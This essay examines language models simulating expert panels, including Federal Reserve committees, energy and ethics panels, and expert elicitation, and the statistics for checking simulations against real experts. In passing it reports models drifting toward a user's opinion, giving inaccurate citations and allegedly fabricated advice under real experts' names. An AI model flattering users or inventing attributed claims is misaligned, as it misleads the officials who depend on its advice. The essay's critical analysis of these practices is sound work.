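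Measures that stand in for the models' errors can also make a panel look better than it is. If every model puts inflation half a point too low on every question, that shared error doesn't change the correlation, and averaging doesn't remove it. Researchers can't easily measure the errors directly, since most of the Clark Center's statements have no agreed answer. Bang and colleagues' survey test did have known answers. When the best model was badly off, the second-best nearly always erred in the same direction, which would happen only about half the time if their errors were independent.

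### Three ways to build a panel

| Panel | What differs between members | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| One model with many personas | Roles, values and stated opinions | Everything the model has learned, and usually the documents in the prompt |
| Several models | Some of the training text, and the post-training | Much of the same public text, and usually the documents |
| Agents given different documents | Information | The model that interprets the documents |

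Personas are the easiest source of variety and probably the weakest. They can give the simulated experts different goals, such as lower inflation or more jobs, but all the experts rely on the same knowledge of how the economy works. Iadisernia and Camassa's 2,368 personas barely disagreed about inflation. Using several companies' models should remove mistakes peculiar to one of them, but models from different companies gave the same answers almost as often as models from the same company.

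Giving panel members different documents gives each of them private information, as members of real committees have. Suppose that half of the variance of each member's error comes from the model, 30 percent from the documents and 20 percent from chance. If fifteen members share the same model and documents, their errors correlate at 0.8, and together they are equivalent to 1.2 independent members. Giving each member its own documents lowers the correlation to 0.5 and raises the effective number to 1.9, assuming the documents are equally good. But a member who sees only one region's figures may know less than one who sees them all, so the panel also needs a way to pool what its members have read.

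Simulated committees seldom give their members different information. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) simulates the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, and gives every member the same economic data. In March 2026, the European Central Bank economist Fédéric Holm-Hadulla, as the discussant of an earlier version, cited evidence that even professionals' beliefs depend on where they get their information, and asked how the debate would change if members read different sources (*Discussion of FOMC in Silico*, 2026).

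### A simulated Federal Reserve committee

In Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation, GPT-4o plays each of the twelve voting members. Before the meeting, every member receives a biography, recent economic figures, a summary of regional conditions, news and the member's own speeches. It then recommends an interest rate and states its confidence. The simulation treats this as a starting belief with a spread:

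spread = 0.25 percentage points × (1 − confidence) ÷ confidence

A member who is 80 percent confident has a spread of 0.06 points, and one who is 50 percent confident has a spread of 0.25. Members with a wider spread change their views more in response to an argument. This may matter little in practice, because every member's average confidence in the published beliefs for April 2026 was between 80 and 85 percent.

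The members first discuss the economy without naming a rate, then say which rate they favor. The chair proposes a rate and the others vote. If a majority dissents, the committee adopts the median of the members' preferred rates.

Kazinnik and Sinclair tested this on 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026, resetting the simulation to the actual interest rate before each meeting. They also fed the same starting opinions into a voting formula that included no discussion.

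| | Average error, all meetings (points) | Average error when the rate changed (points) | Right on rise, cut or hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated discussion | 0.083 | 0.128 | 91% |
| Voting formula | 0.075 | 0.136 | 93% |
| Assume no change | 0.126 | 0.370 | 66% |

The simulation is clearly more accurate than assuming no change, but the discussion among members doesn't improve its accuracy. The discussion does increase agreement, since leaving out either the chair's opening remarks or the round on the economy raised dissent by about 40 percent. The benchmarks don't include a single GPT-4o with the same data and no persona, so the test can't show how much simulating twelve members improves on using one model.

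These figures may also overstate the simulation's accuracy. GPT-4o could recall the outcome of 97 percent of the meetings, although the simulation's error was about the same for the 22 meetings after the training cutoff (0.091 points) as for the earlier ones (0.082). According to Holm-Hadulla, accuracy was much lower in a test without the resets. The first real forecasts, recorded in April 2026, were for a cut at that month's meeting and a rise in June, but the committee held rates both times. Kazinnik and Sinclair report that a corrected version gets both meetings right, but they made the correction afterwards.

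### What a debate between hawks and doves adds

*Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs* (Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa, 2025) comes closer to measuring what a panel adds. It used seven copies of GPT-4o mini to play two hawks, two doves and three neutral members. The copies predicted the committee's decision at 60 meetings. The committee had left rates unchanged at half of them. The copies then saw each other's predictions and reasons and could revise their own, for up to ten rounds.

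The measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of actual rises, cuts and holds that a method identifies with the share of its predictions that are correct. Seven copies without labels scored 0.399 by majority vote. Adding the labels raised the score to 0.415, and adding debate raised it to 0.476. The gain from debate could come from as few as two meetings. The full system correctly predicted 31 of the 60 meetings, while always predicting "hold" would have been correct for 30.

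Takano and colleagues' counts suggest that debate increases the models' bias towards "hold", although the paper concludes the opposite. Without labels, 67 percent of the individual predictions were "hold". The labels lowered this to 56 percent, but the debate raised it to 70 percent, removing the variety that the labels had added.

### Does a correct decision mean that the members are faithful?

A committee's decision can be right even if many of its members are wrong. If five members are each right two times in three and err independently, their majority is right 79 percent of the time. A panel is useful because its members' errors can cancel out, but this also hides those errors from anyone who sees only the final decision.

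This seems to have happened in *MiniFed*, by Seok, Wen and colleagues (2024), which used GPT-4o mini to replay the eight meetings of 2018. Five simulated officials debated and voted, with a simulated economist proposing the options and a simulated lawyer commenting on them. The simulated committee reached the real decision six times. The simulated Jerome Powell matched the vote of the real one, who became chair that February, at 86 percent of his meetings. The simulated William Dudley scored 88 percent, but half of that score rests on votes the real Dudley never cast, because the paper lists him as voting at all eight meetings although he retired in June. The other three regular members scored between 37.5 and 75 percent. The real officials always voted with the majority, and the real committee raised rates at half of the meetings, so a coin toss would have matched about 50 percent of their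 votes.

Some of the correct votes are also easy to explain. In the sample prompt for the May meeting, Powell's viewpoint is to keep interest rates unchanged, which is what the committee did.

*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher score. The best version of the system correctly predicted the committee's decision at 15 of the 16 meetings in 2023 and 2024 (93.75 percent). Its three voting members are types derived from past officials: "Regional Pragmatists", "Academic Balancers" and "Central Policymakers". Because the types don't correspond to real people, Hou and colleagues compare each type's vote with the committee's decision. The inputs include the probability of each decision implied by futures prices, and the most probable decision shortly before a meeting is usually the right one. The baselines include a linear regression and MiniFed, but not a forecast that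 simply picks the decision with the highest market probability.

Even the simulation with named members can predict the rate correctly while missing how individual members vote. In an earlier draft of their paper, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2025) simulated the July 2025 meeting. Their simulated committee settled on 4.42 percent, within the range the real committee kept, and nobody dissented. At the real meeting, Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller voted for a cut.

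The 2026 version has a similar problem. For a scenario in which Powell stays on as chair and an oil shock fades, the appendix's text reports 51 dissents at 30 simulated meetings, most often by the doves Neel Kashkari and Waller. Its tables report 22 dissents at 60 meetings, most often by the hawks Lorie Logan and Beth Hammack. The tables probably come from an earlier version of the simulation. Interest rates stayed roughly unchanged in both sets of results, so a reader couldn't tell from the rate alone which dissenters were more realistic. The overall frequency of dissent isn't evidence of realism either, because Kazinnik and Sinclair adjusted the dissent threshold to match the historical record.

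A proper test would compare each simulated member with the real one. The Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its meetings after five years, and researchers have used old ones to estimate which rate each member preferred. Kazinnik and Sinclair use such estimates to check that the range of simulated preferences is plausible. They could also check whether the simulation puts the right members at each end of that range.

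### Political pressure as a shared error

Kazinnik and Sinclair also use their simulated committee for experiments that nobody could run on the real one. In one, the president wants the rate cut by one percentage point. Pressuring only the chair has almost no effect. Even when the chair proposes exactly the president's rate, nearly all the other members dissent, so the median decides the outcome. The committee ends up at 3.80 percent, compared with 3.81 percent without pressure. This result follows largely from the voting rule they built in.

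In another version, every member hears about a public campaign for the lower rate. The message contains no economic news, but it lowers the final rate by about 0.10 points compared with private pressure. A public demand for a rate one point higher raises the final rate by 0.12 points. Repeated runs also give more similar results. So the members agree more closely on a rate that has moved for no economic reason, and averaging can't correct the shift because it affects all of them.

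Kazinnik and Sinclair interpret the president's public demand as a focal point that helps members coordinate, but GPT-4o may just be moving towards a number in its prompt. The experiment is better evidence about GPT-4o than about central bankers until someone runs a control with the same number and no president, which would help separate the two explanations.

### A panel for Germany's energy transition

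Some simulated panels have no real counterpart to compare them with. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, used one to build scenarios for Germany's energy system up to 2050. A single model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, played five experts in one conversation, with one each for policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. Ross and Ross instructed the experts to be argumentative and not to converge too quickly, but required them to agree on every item.

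The simulated experts chose 15 factors, such as public acceptance and the role of hydrogen, and gave each one three possible states. They then scored how strongly each state of one factor supports or hinders each state of another. A scenario is consistent if every factor is in the state that the others support most. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations with random disturbances. The language model that had played the experts then played ten stakeholders, who chose one of the resulting pathways. Three more simulated experts turned that pathway into numbers for energy models. It reaches net-zero emissions and makes only limited use of hydrogen.

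Ross and Ross note that human panels are slow, expensive and often dominated by a few people, and that they rarely record dissent. Their simulated panel left more than 250,000 words of transcript, so a reader can trace every judgment. This doesn't show that real experts would share those judgments, and the paper reports no comparison with human experts. The panel's choice of a net-zero pathway is also weak evidence of what stakeholders would prefer, because the panel's instructions were to prefer such pathways unless it could justify an exception. All the disagreements in the transcript also come from one model. Ross and Ross suggest using different models for different experts, which would make the errors at least somewhat more independent.

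### An ethics panel with two members replaced

ADEPT, a system developed at Oxford, simulates ethics committees. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) gave it a case in which 58 patients need ventilators and only 32 are available. OpenAI's o3 played six committee members, who each made an opening statement, replied to the others and voted on four rules. Zohny then ran the debate again with a Kantian philosopher and a legal adviser replacing a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, whose approach emphasizes relationships.

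Both panels voted 4–2 for the same rule, which ranks patients by their chances and breaks ties with a lottery that favors health workers and people from deprived areas. At least one member who sat on both panels voted differently the second time.

| Member | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Ranking with lottery | Ranking with lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassess patients and reallocate ventilators | Ranking with lottery |
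| Consequentialist | Reassess patients and reallocate ventilators | Ranking with lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Ranking with lottery | Allocate once, never reallocate |

The arguments also changed between the two debates. In the first, the consequentialist calculated that reallocating ventilators would save six to nine more people than leaving them in place. In the second, after the legal adviser had warned of breaches of the right to life, the consequentialist put a value on lawsuits and lost public trust and reached the opposite conclusion. Zohny notes that it never explained where these values came from. The care ethicist supported one argument with inaccurate citations.

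The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, a blog post about the study, attributes the nurse's change of vote to the legal adviser. That is plausible, but each panel met only once, and o3's replies vary from run to run. Repeating the first debate with the same six members would show how often the nurse changes sides anyway. The rule's second win is not independent support for it either. Zohny acknowledges that o3 may lean towards solutions that seem fair and uncontroversial, in which case almost any panel would choose the rule.

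### The power to pick the panel

The choice of members can also change the outcome. In another of Kazinnik and Sinclair's experiments, unemployment rises while inflation stays high. A simulation of the actual committee cuts rates by 0.66 points over four meetings. With four of the twelve members replaced by past hawks, it raises them by 0.43 points, and with four replaced by past doves, it cuts them by 1.24, a difference of about 1.7 points. The added hawks and doves differ by only 0.37 points on average at the first meeting, but the gap grows because each meeting starts from the rate set at the previous one. Replacing the chair has no detectable effect.

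Whoever writes the descriptions has a similar power. In an early version, the simulated Kevin Warsh, Powell's successor, sided with the doves, but with a fuller description he moved to the middle of the committee. Kazinnik and Sinclair call the first result an artifact of how the earlier persona represented his current views.

The method that Ross and Ross use to rank pathways shows how this power works even when every member is faithful. The panel agrees on one score for each pathway on each criterion, and each stakeholder gives the criteria different weights:

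value of a pathway = average over stakeholders of (sum over criteria of weight × score)

Suppose pathway A scores 5 for cost and 2 for nature, while B scores 3 and 4. Industry stakeholders give cost a weight of 0.8 and nature 0.2, and environmental stakeholders do the reverse.

| Panel | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 industry, 4 environmental | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| 4 industry, 6 environmental | 3.32 | 3.56 |

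Replacing two of the ten stakeholders changes the winner without anyone changing a score or a weight. Ross and Ross present this sensitivity as an advantage, because a government can see how different groups would affect the choice. That works if the government publishes the results for every panel it tried. But someone who wants pathway A can keep changing the panel until A wins and publish only that transcript. Governments can also pick human panels to get the answer they want, but that takes longer, and a real economist can refuse to join or complain in public.

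One safeguard is to fix the panel's members and their descriptions before the first run. Another is to have supporters and opponents of a policy each choose half of the panel, then run it many times with different members and report how often each option wins.

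## The case for and against replacing expert consultation

Economists at several central banks have tested language models as substitutes for people they would otherwise have to ask. Researchers at the Bank of Italy simulated professional forecasters, and researchers at the Bank of England simulated households. The published tests don't show that either bank takes advice from a simulated panel, or that any public body has replaced a real panel with a simulated one. But officials can consult a chatbot without announcing it, so informal use may be wider than the published work suggests.

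Simulated experts differ from simulated members of the public. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes simulated focus groups for political campaigns, and *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations* (Rountree and Gastil, 2026) proposes simulated assemblies of citizens. Those simulations succeed if they match what people think, but governments consult experts partly because experts are more likely to be right. Software that summarizes replies to a public consultation doesn't simulate anyone. Every opinion in its summary should come from a real respondent, and an official can check the summary against the replies.

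### The argument for replacement

The case for replacing consultation with simulation runs as follows:

1. Policymakers need experts for their judgments.
2. A model can predict those judgments from text.
3. Simulation is cheaper and faster than consultation, and every office can use it.
4. So simulated experts can stand in for real ones.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a prediction of a judgment would also have to be worth as much as the judgment itself. If a model could predict most of a doctor's diagnoses from what patients write on a form, the doctor would still be worth seeing, because her diagnosis also depends on examining the patient. The model's mistakes would tend to occur when the examination turned up something unexpected.

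### What experts provide besides answers

For some purposes the first premise is nearly true. Many users of a forecasters' survey look only at the median, and many readers of a Clark Center poll look only at the chart. A simulation that reproduced the chart exactly would serve them just as well.

During a consultation, an expert can decline to answer, an option that Gürdal and Torul's models didn't have. A researcher could easily add this option, but a model's refusal would be hard to interpret, since assistants also hedge on questions they could answer.

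An expert can also reject the question. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) gives an example from the British government. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice launched Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion reform that handed many probation cases to 21 private companies and paid them by results. Reoffending figures take two years to arrive, and nobody can attribute them to a particular company. If an official had asked a simulated panel how much to pay for each percentage point of improvement, the panel might well have supplied a figure, whereas a probation officer could have replied that no figure would work.

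Real advisers can also be held to account. A parliamentary committee can question an economist who recommended a failed policy, and colleagues will remember the advice. A simulated economist faces neither consequence, and the official who wrote its prompt may find it convenient to blame the panel. But accountability for human advice is often weak as well, partly because the minister is responsible for the decision either way. Much human advice also leaves no record, whereas a simulated panel can leave a full transcript.

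Rountree and Gastil want people who run simulations to disclose the software, its training data, the prompts, the number of runs and how the results affected the decision. Users of commercial models couldn't fully comply, since many developers don't reveal their training data.

Rountree and Gastil also object to full replacement on democratic grounds. They borrow the political theorist Cristina Lafont's term "anti-democratic shortcut" for a process in which people must defer blindly to a computer program. Their argument concerns citizens, who can claim a right to be heard on decisions that affect them. Economists have no comparable right to be consulted as economists, so the objection is weaker for an expert panel. But the public still needs reasons to trust expert advice, and "forty economists support this" is a better reason than "a model predicts that forty economists would support this",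 at least until the model has a long record of being right.

They don't apply their own rule consistently. They write that AI should not replace taking the time to engage real people, but later suggest that cash-strapped local governments could use simulations instead of citizens' assemblies. The exception is understandable, because such governments might otherwise hold no assembly at all. But simulations meant to supplement consultation would then replace it in the places with the least money to check the results.

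### Knowledge that text doesn't contain

The second premise has some support. Most of the models that Gürdal and Torul tested gave the panel's most common answer more often than the average panelist did. Academic economists also publish their reasoning, so much of what they would tell a minister about rent control is already in print.

The case for replacing experts is much weaker when their knowledge never reaches print. A bank supervisor may know which lenders are in trouble, and a prison officer may know which rules nobody follows. Governments consult them in private because this information isn't public, and a model trained on public text won't have it. Even a professor may distrust a published result for reasons she has only given to colleagues. Replacing a panel of professors would therefore lose some knowledge too, though probably less than replacing a panel of practitioners.

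Experts also may not have formed a judgment until someone asks for it. If a trading partner announces an unusual new tariff, economists will have to read the details, argue with colleagues and perhaps do some calculations before they know what they think. A model with web search can read the same announcement, but it then has to predict what the economists will conclude.

Models are likely to predict experts least accurately when the experts would depart from the usual view. The models that simulated Supreme Court justices were about half as accurate on dissents as on majority opinions. A minister learns most from unexpected advice, so a model's average accuracy overstates how useful its advice would be.

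If the second premise were true, it would also weaken the case for simulating experts. An official who believed that a criminologist's judgment follows from published research could ask the model for that research instead of asking it to simulate the criminologist. Gilbert describes a directive of April 2022 that told prison staff in England and Wales to stop calling prisoners "residents". The people behind the directive had presumably not read the 60 years of research on how labels affect offenders. A model could have found that research in minutes without simulating an expert. Gilbert stresses that the findings are mixed, and an official would see this more easily in a summary of the evidence than in one simulated expert's verdict.

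### Cheap advice and who pays for it

The third premise is the strongest. Real consultation is often too slow to affect a decision. Organizers set up Oregon's citizens' assembly on Covid-19 recovery quickly, but it met in July and August 2020, months after the pandemic reached the state. Rountree and Gastil imagine a health official in New Zealand who prepares simulations before the next pandemic. When a new virus appears, the official could have a simulated debate within minutes, spend an hour editing a five-page summary and gather comments from real communities within 72 hours. Even in this example, the simulation gives real people something to respond to and doesn't replace them.

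Many decisions also get no expert advice. Gilbert recalls more than once seeing "four blokes from the same school" make policy overnight in a room in Downing Street. Even a mediocre simulated panel might improve on that, since it would probably raise the obvious objections.

However, governments sometimes ignore the expert advice they already have. The British government went ahead with its Transforming Rehabilitation probation reforms without a pilot and over the objections of probation staff. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but those who did committed 22 percent more offenses each, and ending the contracts early cost another £467 million. Ministers could have overruled simulated probation officers even more easily than they overruled the real ones.

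Simulating experts is cheap, but checking the simulations adds to the cost because it requires asking real experts at least occasionally. Simulations improve when the prompt contains recent answers from real people, as Graham and colleagues found with finance chiefs. An office that stops consulting experts therefore saves money but no longer produces answers that others could use to improve their own simulations.

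Suppose ten offices each need advice. A panel of real experts costs $10,000, and its advice is worth $15,000 to an office. A simulation costs almost nothing, and its advice is worth $12,000 if recent expert answers are available but $3,000 if they aren't.

| What the offices do | Value of the advice | Cost per office | Net benefit per office |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten consult real experts | $15,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
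| One simulates while nine consult | $12,000 for the one | $0 for the one | $12,000 for the one |
| All ten simulate | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| All ten simulate and share the cost of one real panel | $12,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

Each office does better by simulating while the others consult, but if they all simulate, they end up worse off than when they started. Sharing a real panel is the best of the four arrangements, provided its answers are relevant to all ten offices' questions. The figures are invented, and the real loss might be smaller, because economists also write papers and columns that no government asked for. The loss would probably be greatest for survey answers, which experts give only when asked.

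Simulated opinions could also influence real ones. Jennifer Stromer-Galley of Syracuse University, whom Karpas interviewed, worries that politicians will learn from AI what the public thinks and then reflect it back to the public. Something similar could happen with experts if officials published a simulated consensus of economists, real economists and journalists took it as evidence of what the profession believes, and later models repeated it.

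### Simulated and human panels on the same task

Direct comparisons of simulated and human panels on advisory work seem to be rare. Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, lists one about questionnaires that measure trust between physicians and the families of children in emergency care or surgery. Before using a new questionnaire, researchers usually ask experts whether each item is relevant, a step called content validation. In this study, simulated and human panels judged the items' relevance in parallel over two rounds. The human panel had seven experts, and the simulated experts were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4 with persona prompts.

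The panels agreed on 88.9 to 100 percent of the items, depending on the questionnaire and the round. Every section of both questionnaires passed with both kinds of panel. The researchers conclude that simulated experts could help shorten this preliminary work from months to weeks.

Agreement of this kind is weak evidence if both panels approved nearly everything, as the pass rate suggests. If each panel approved 95 percent of items at random, the share on which they agreed would be:

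0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5 percent

A model that rated every item relevant would also have done well. A harder test would include some irrelevant items to check whether the simulated panel rejected them.

The researchers also measured agreement within each panel by Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

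Kappa for agreement between panel members ranged from 0.20 to 1.00. The lowest value had a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.63, so those panel members may have agreed no more often than chance would predict. Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. For example, if chance would produce 90.5 percent agreement, observed agreement of 92.4 percent gives a kappa of 0.20.

Estimating an unknown quantity is harder than judging whether an item is relevant. In structured elicitation, experts work from a shared dossier of evidence, state how likely different values are, and then check and revise their estimates. A trial in summer 2025 used one such procedure, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, with ten language models. The models estimated the length of the largest living giant squid and the percentage by which British mortality would fall if fine-particle pollution met the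 World Health Organization's guidelines. Each model answered both questions five times.

All the models gave coherent first estimates with reasons. When asked to check and revise those estimates, about half the models sometimes changed their numbers in ways that contradicted their own reasoning. The final median estimates for the squid ranged from about 12 to 18 meters. The trial shows that models can follow most of the procedure, but it doesn't show whether they match experts, because no human panel seems to have answered alongside them. The models were also told to use only the dossier, but GPT-4o's failure to ignore later information in other tests suggests that models may not follow such an instruction.

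The trial tested only whether a model could serve as a "straw man" expert, whose estimate the real experts could compare with their own.

### Consent and attribution

A user who simulates a named economist instead of "a monetarist" attributes the answer to a person rather than a school of thought. That person may never have agreed to be simulated and may disagree with what the model writes.

In August 2025 Grammarly, a writing assistant, launched a paid feature called Expert Review. According to the complaint in *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), the software first displayed a message that it was finding experts to review the customer's text, then showed comments next to passages under the names of people such as the novelist Stephen King and the journalist Julia Angwin. Customers who clicked on a comment got a longer suggestion, described as "inspired" by the expert, and a button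 for inserting an example. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* adds that the experts included living and dead academics, and that none of those it listed appeared to have given permission.

Angwin learned of the feature from another journalist's newsletter. *Why I'm suing Grammarly* (Angwin, 2026) describes some of the advice as bland and some as fabricated. For a news article about hospital websites sending private health information to Facebook, the software suggested opening with an invented patient named Laura. An investigative journalist who gave such advice could lose her reputation.

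On 11 March 2026, Angwin sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, in federal court in New York on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name the feature had used without consent. That week, the company said it would disable the feature. Its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, told The Atlantic that the company "believes the legal claims are without merit" and would defend itself. As of June 2026, Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) listed John Koeltl as the judge and showed no coverage beyond the filing. There seem to be no reports of a ruling or settlement, so Angwin's claims are still allegations.

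The claims don't depend on whether the simulation was accurate. Under California's common law, as the complaint describes it, a plaintiff must show that the defendant used her identity to its own advantage, without her consent, and that this injured her. Even a perfect simulation of Angwin could meet all of these conditions if she hadn't agreed to it.

The New York statute that Angwin invokes covers the use of a living person's name for advertising or trade, so it probably wouldn't apply to a finance ministry that simulated a well-known economist for internal use. It wouldn't protect dead economists such as Milton Friedman either. The ethical problem would remain, because a living economist could become known inside the ministry for opinions she doesn't hold and has no chance to correct. Asking her permission and showing her the answers would help, although she might change them to make herself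 look wiser.

Even when permission has been given, a reader may not know how to interpret a surprising answer. In *From Role to Person*, Andersson and Elmqvist (2026) discuss this problem for agents that stand in for absent colleagues. The agent's picture of the colleague may be incomplete, the model may have made something up, or the colleague may really hold a view the reader didn't know about. Andersson and Elmqvist argue that the reader can't tell from the outside which explanation is correct, and so can't learn when to trust the agent.

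Andersson and Elmqvist base their argument on designing such a system, not on an experiment, and it seems too pessimistic when the real colleague is available. A reader can check the agent's answers with the colleague and, after enough questions, will know when the agent tends to be wrong. The problem becomes permanent if the agent replaces the colleague, because nobody asks the colleague any more. Andersson and Elmqvist propose marking which statements are inferences and which the person wrote, citing the document behind each claim, and giving readers an easy way to take their doubts to the person. With a simulated economist, the first two remedies would let a minister tell whether a statement came from a 2019 paper or was a model's guess about this year's tariff.

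### Weaker uses

Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale whom Karpas interviewed, has proposed rules for when political parties may use simulated focus groups. Under these rules, a party shouldn't use them to understand how voters make sense of politics. Whether it may use them to help with a decision depends on how serious and reversible the decision is and how closely the simulation resembles real voters. Novelli accepts them for internal brainstorming but not for deciding whether to join an alliance.

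The same reasoning supports using simulated experts to prepare for a consultation. The uses in this table differ in how closely the simulation must match real experts and how likely someone is to notice a mistake.

| Use | What the simulation has to get right | How a mistake comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing questions | Which questions are worth asking | The real experts find a question pointless |
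| Finding missing objections | Whether the objection is sound | Someone checks the argument |
| Rehearsing a meeting | How the people attending will react | The meeting goes differently |
| Replacing the panel | What the experts would conclude | Perhaps only when the policy fails |

Whether a simulation is faithful to real experts hardly matters when it is used to find objections. If a simulated monetarist points out that a spending plan ignores how the central bank will respond, the point is worth considering even if no real monetarist would have made it. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* accepts role-play and rapid hypothesis testing as uses for language models, provided that researchers validate the output against human data. That condition makes sense for claims about what people think, but an objection doesn't need such validation because an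 official can judge it on its merits. However, a simulated panel may miss objections, and an official who assumes it has raised them all may not call the practitioner who knows why the plan will fail.

Rehearsal requires a more faithful simulation. Andersson and Elmqvist suggest simulating how a colleague would respond to a proposal before presenting it. Rountree and Gastil would let trainee facilitators interrupt a simulated discussion, see how the participants react and try again, then review the attempts with an experienced professional. But assistants tend to move towards the user's opinion, so a simulated critic may give in where the real one wouldn't and leave the official overconfident. It is safer to ask for the critic's objections before revealing which policy the official prefers.

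In structured elicitation too, experts who see a model's confident estimate first may anchor on it, so the facilitator should collect the experts' estimates before showing them the model's.

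## How faithful a simulation must be for policy advice

A simulation that is too inaccurate for one decision can be accurate enough for another. Suppose an official will recommend a policy if at least 60 percent of economists support it. On similar questions in the past, simulated support typically differed from real support by about 10 percentage points. If simulated support for this policy is 90 percent, an error of the usual size wouldn't change the recommendation. If it is 66 percent, real support could easily be below 60, so the official still has to ask some economists.

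### When an error would change the decision

If past errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, the official can estimate the chance that real support is below 60 percent. That chance is about 27 percent when simulated support is 66 percent, and about 0.1 percent when it is 90 percent.

The second figure is too optimistic if simulations occasionally go badly wrong. In the survey test by Bang and colleagues, a tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. If the same pattern held here, most errors would be around 7 points, but one in ten would be around 22. The chance that real support is below 60 percent would then be about 23 percent if the simulation gives 66 percent, and 0.9 percent if it gives 90.

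Whether a 0.9 percent chance of a wrong recommendation is low enough depends on how much the mistake would cost. If it would cost $1 million, the expected loss from relying on the simulated 90 percent is about $9,000, slightly less than the $10,000 for a real panel in the earlier example. If it would cost $10 million, the expected loss is $90,000, and the official should pay for the panel. At 66 percent, the panel is worth paying for in both cases, provided it would come close to settling the question.

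A panel of real experts may also misjudge how much of their profession supports a policy. If 60 percent of economists support it, a random sample of 40 would typically miss that figure by about 8 percentage points. It is therefore unfair to reject a simulation merely because it has errors. An official should compare it with the consultation their office could afford.

Judging whether a simulation is faithful enough for policy advice requires a record of its errors on similar questions, and similarity is easy to overstate. *Beyond WEIRD* (2025) compared GPT-4's simulated answers to policy surveys with real ones from the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The simulated answers were reasonably similar to the real ones on average, but the correlations tended to be weaker outside the United States. A good record on American economists may therefore be weak evidence that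 a model can simulate Saudi ones. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that researchers have to establish validity for each procedure and each application, which would mean compiling a separate record for each new prompt or model.

The direction of past errors also matters, because a constant error is much easier to correct than an unpredictable one. The simulated participants in *Beyond WEIRD* were generally more progressive and more financially literate than the real ones. If simulated economists had overstated support by 10 points on every past question, the official could lower a simulated 66 percent to 56.

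### Correcting a simulation with real answers

The official can also measure the error on the new question itself by asking a few real economists. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this.

Suppose the official has profiles of 200 real economists, and simulated support across all of them is 72 percent. The official then picks 25 of the 200 at random and asks them directly. Of these 25, 60 percent support the policy, but 76 percent of their own simulations did. The correction subtracts the error found among the 25 from the figure for all 200:

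corrected support = simulated support among all 200 − (simulated support among the 25 − real support among the 25)

= 72 − (76 − 60) = 56 percent

The official can do the same calculation starting from the real answers. In the simulations, the 25 are 4 points more favorable than the whole group, so the official lowers their real figure of 60 percent to 56 percent.

If the 25 economists are chosen at random, the correction removes the model's bias on average, however inaccurate the model is. If only economists who feel strongly reply, the estimate is biased toward their views. An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise, and whether this one is more precise than the 25 answers alone depends on whether each simulated economist resembles the real one. Both simulations in this table give 19 yeses among the 25, while the real economists give 15.

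| | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 15 | 11 |
| Simulation yes, economist no | 4 | 8 |
| Simulation no, economist yes | 0 | 4 |
| Both say no | 6 | 2 |
| Variance of the differences | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Typical error of the corrected estimate | 6.9 points | 12.6 points |

To find the variance, the official counts each yes as 1 and each no as 0, and subtracts every economist's answer from the simulated one. The typical error is then:

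typical error = √(variance × (1/25 − 1/200))

The variance for the plain survey is that of the real answers, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which gives a typical error of 9.2 points. Correcting a simulation is therefore more accurate than the plain survey only if the differences vary less than the real answers do. Simulation A meets this condition, and correcting it is as accurate as surveying about 41 of the 200 economists. Simulation B has the same totals but matches individuals no better than chance, so correcting it is only as accurate as surveying 14, and the official would have done better to use the survey alone.

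In this example, the correction helps only if simulated and real answers correlate at more than about 0.44. A simulation based only on each economist's school would probably fall short of that. In the earlier example of Keynesians and monetarists, school explained 14 percent of the variation in answers, so such a simulation couldn't correlate with individuals' answers at more than 0.37.

*Necessary for What?* (2026) suggests that a simulated economist could answer according to the label of a school rather than the individual's own views. It found that simulated respondents built from real people's records still answered largely as their demographic labels would suggest. When the researchers gave the model another respondent's profile, the differences between groups followed the profile shown. An official could run a similar check by comparing each economist's answers with the simulation of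 a different economist from the same school. If they match that simulation as well as they match the economist's own, the simulation is following the label.

A more cautious version of the correction applies only part of the adjustment:

corrected support = real support among the 25 − weight × (simulated support among the 25 − simulated support among all 200)

A weight of 1 gives 56 percent, and a weight of 0 gives the plain survey's 60. The best weight is about 0.8 for simulation A and roughly zero for B. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between simulated and real answers. A correlation of 0.2, about what the digital twins of ordinary Americans achieved, would reduce the variance by only 4 percent. For simulations of the finance chiefs that had their earlier ratings in the prompt, the reduction could approach half,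 though some of that accuracy came from following changes in mood between quarters. The official would also have to estimate the best weight from only 25 real answers.

Adding predicted responses to real ones has so far brought small gains. Hullman and colleagues cite a study that added 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 real ones, which made the estimate as precise as one from at most 11,275 real decisions. In another study, which started with 100 real survey answers, the gain was up to 14 percent.

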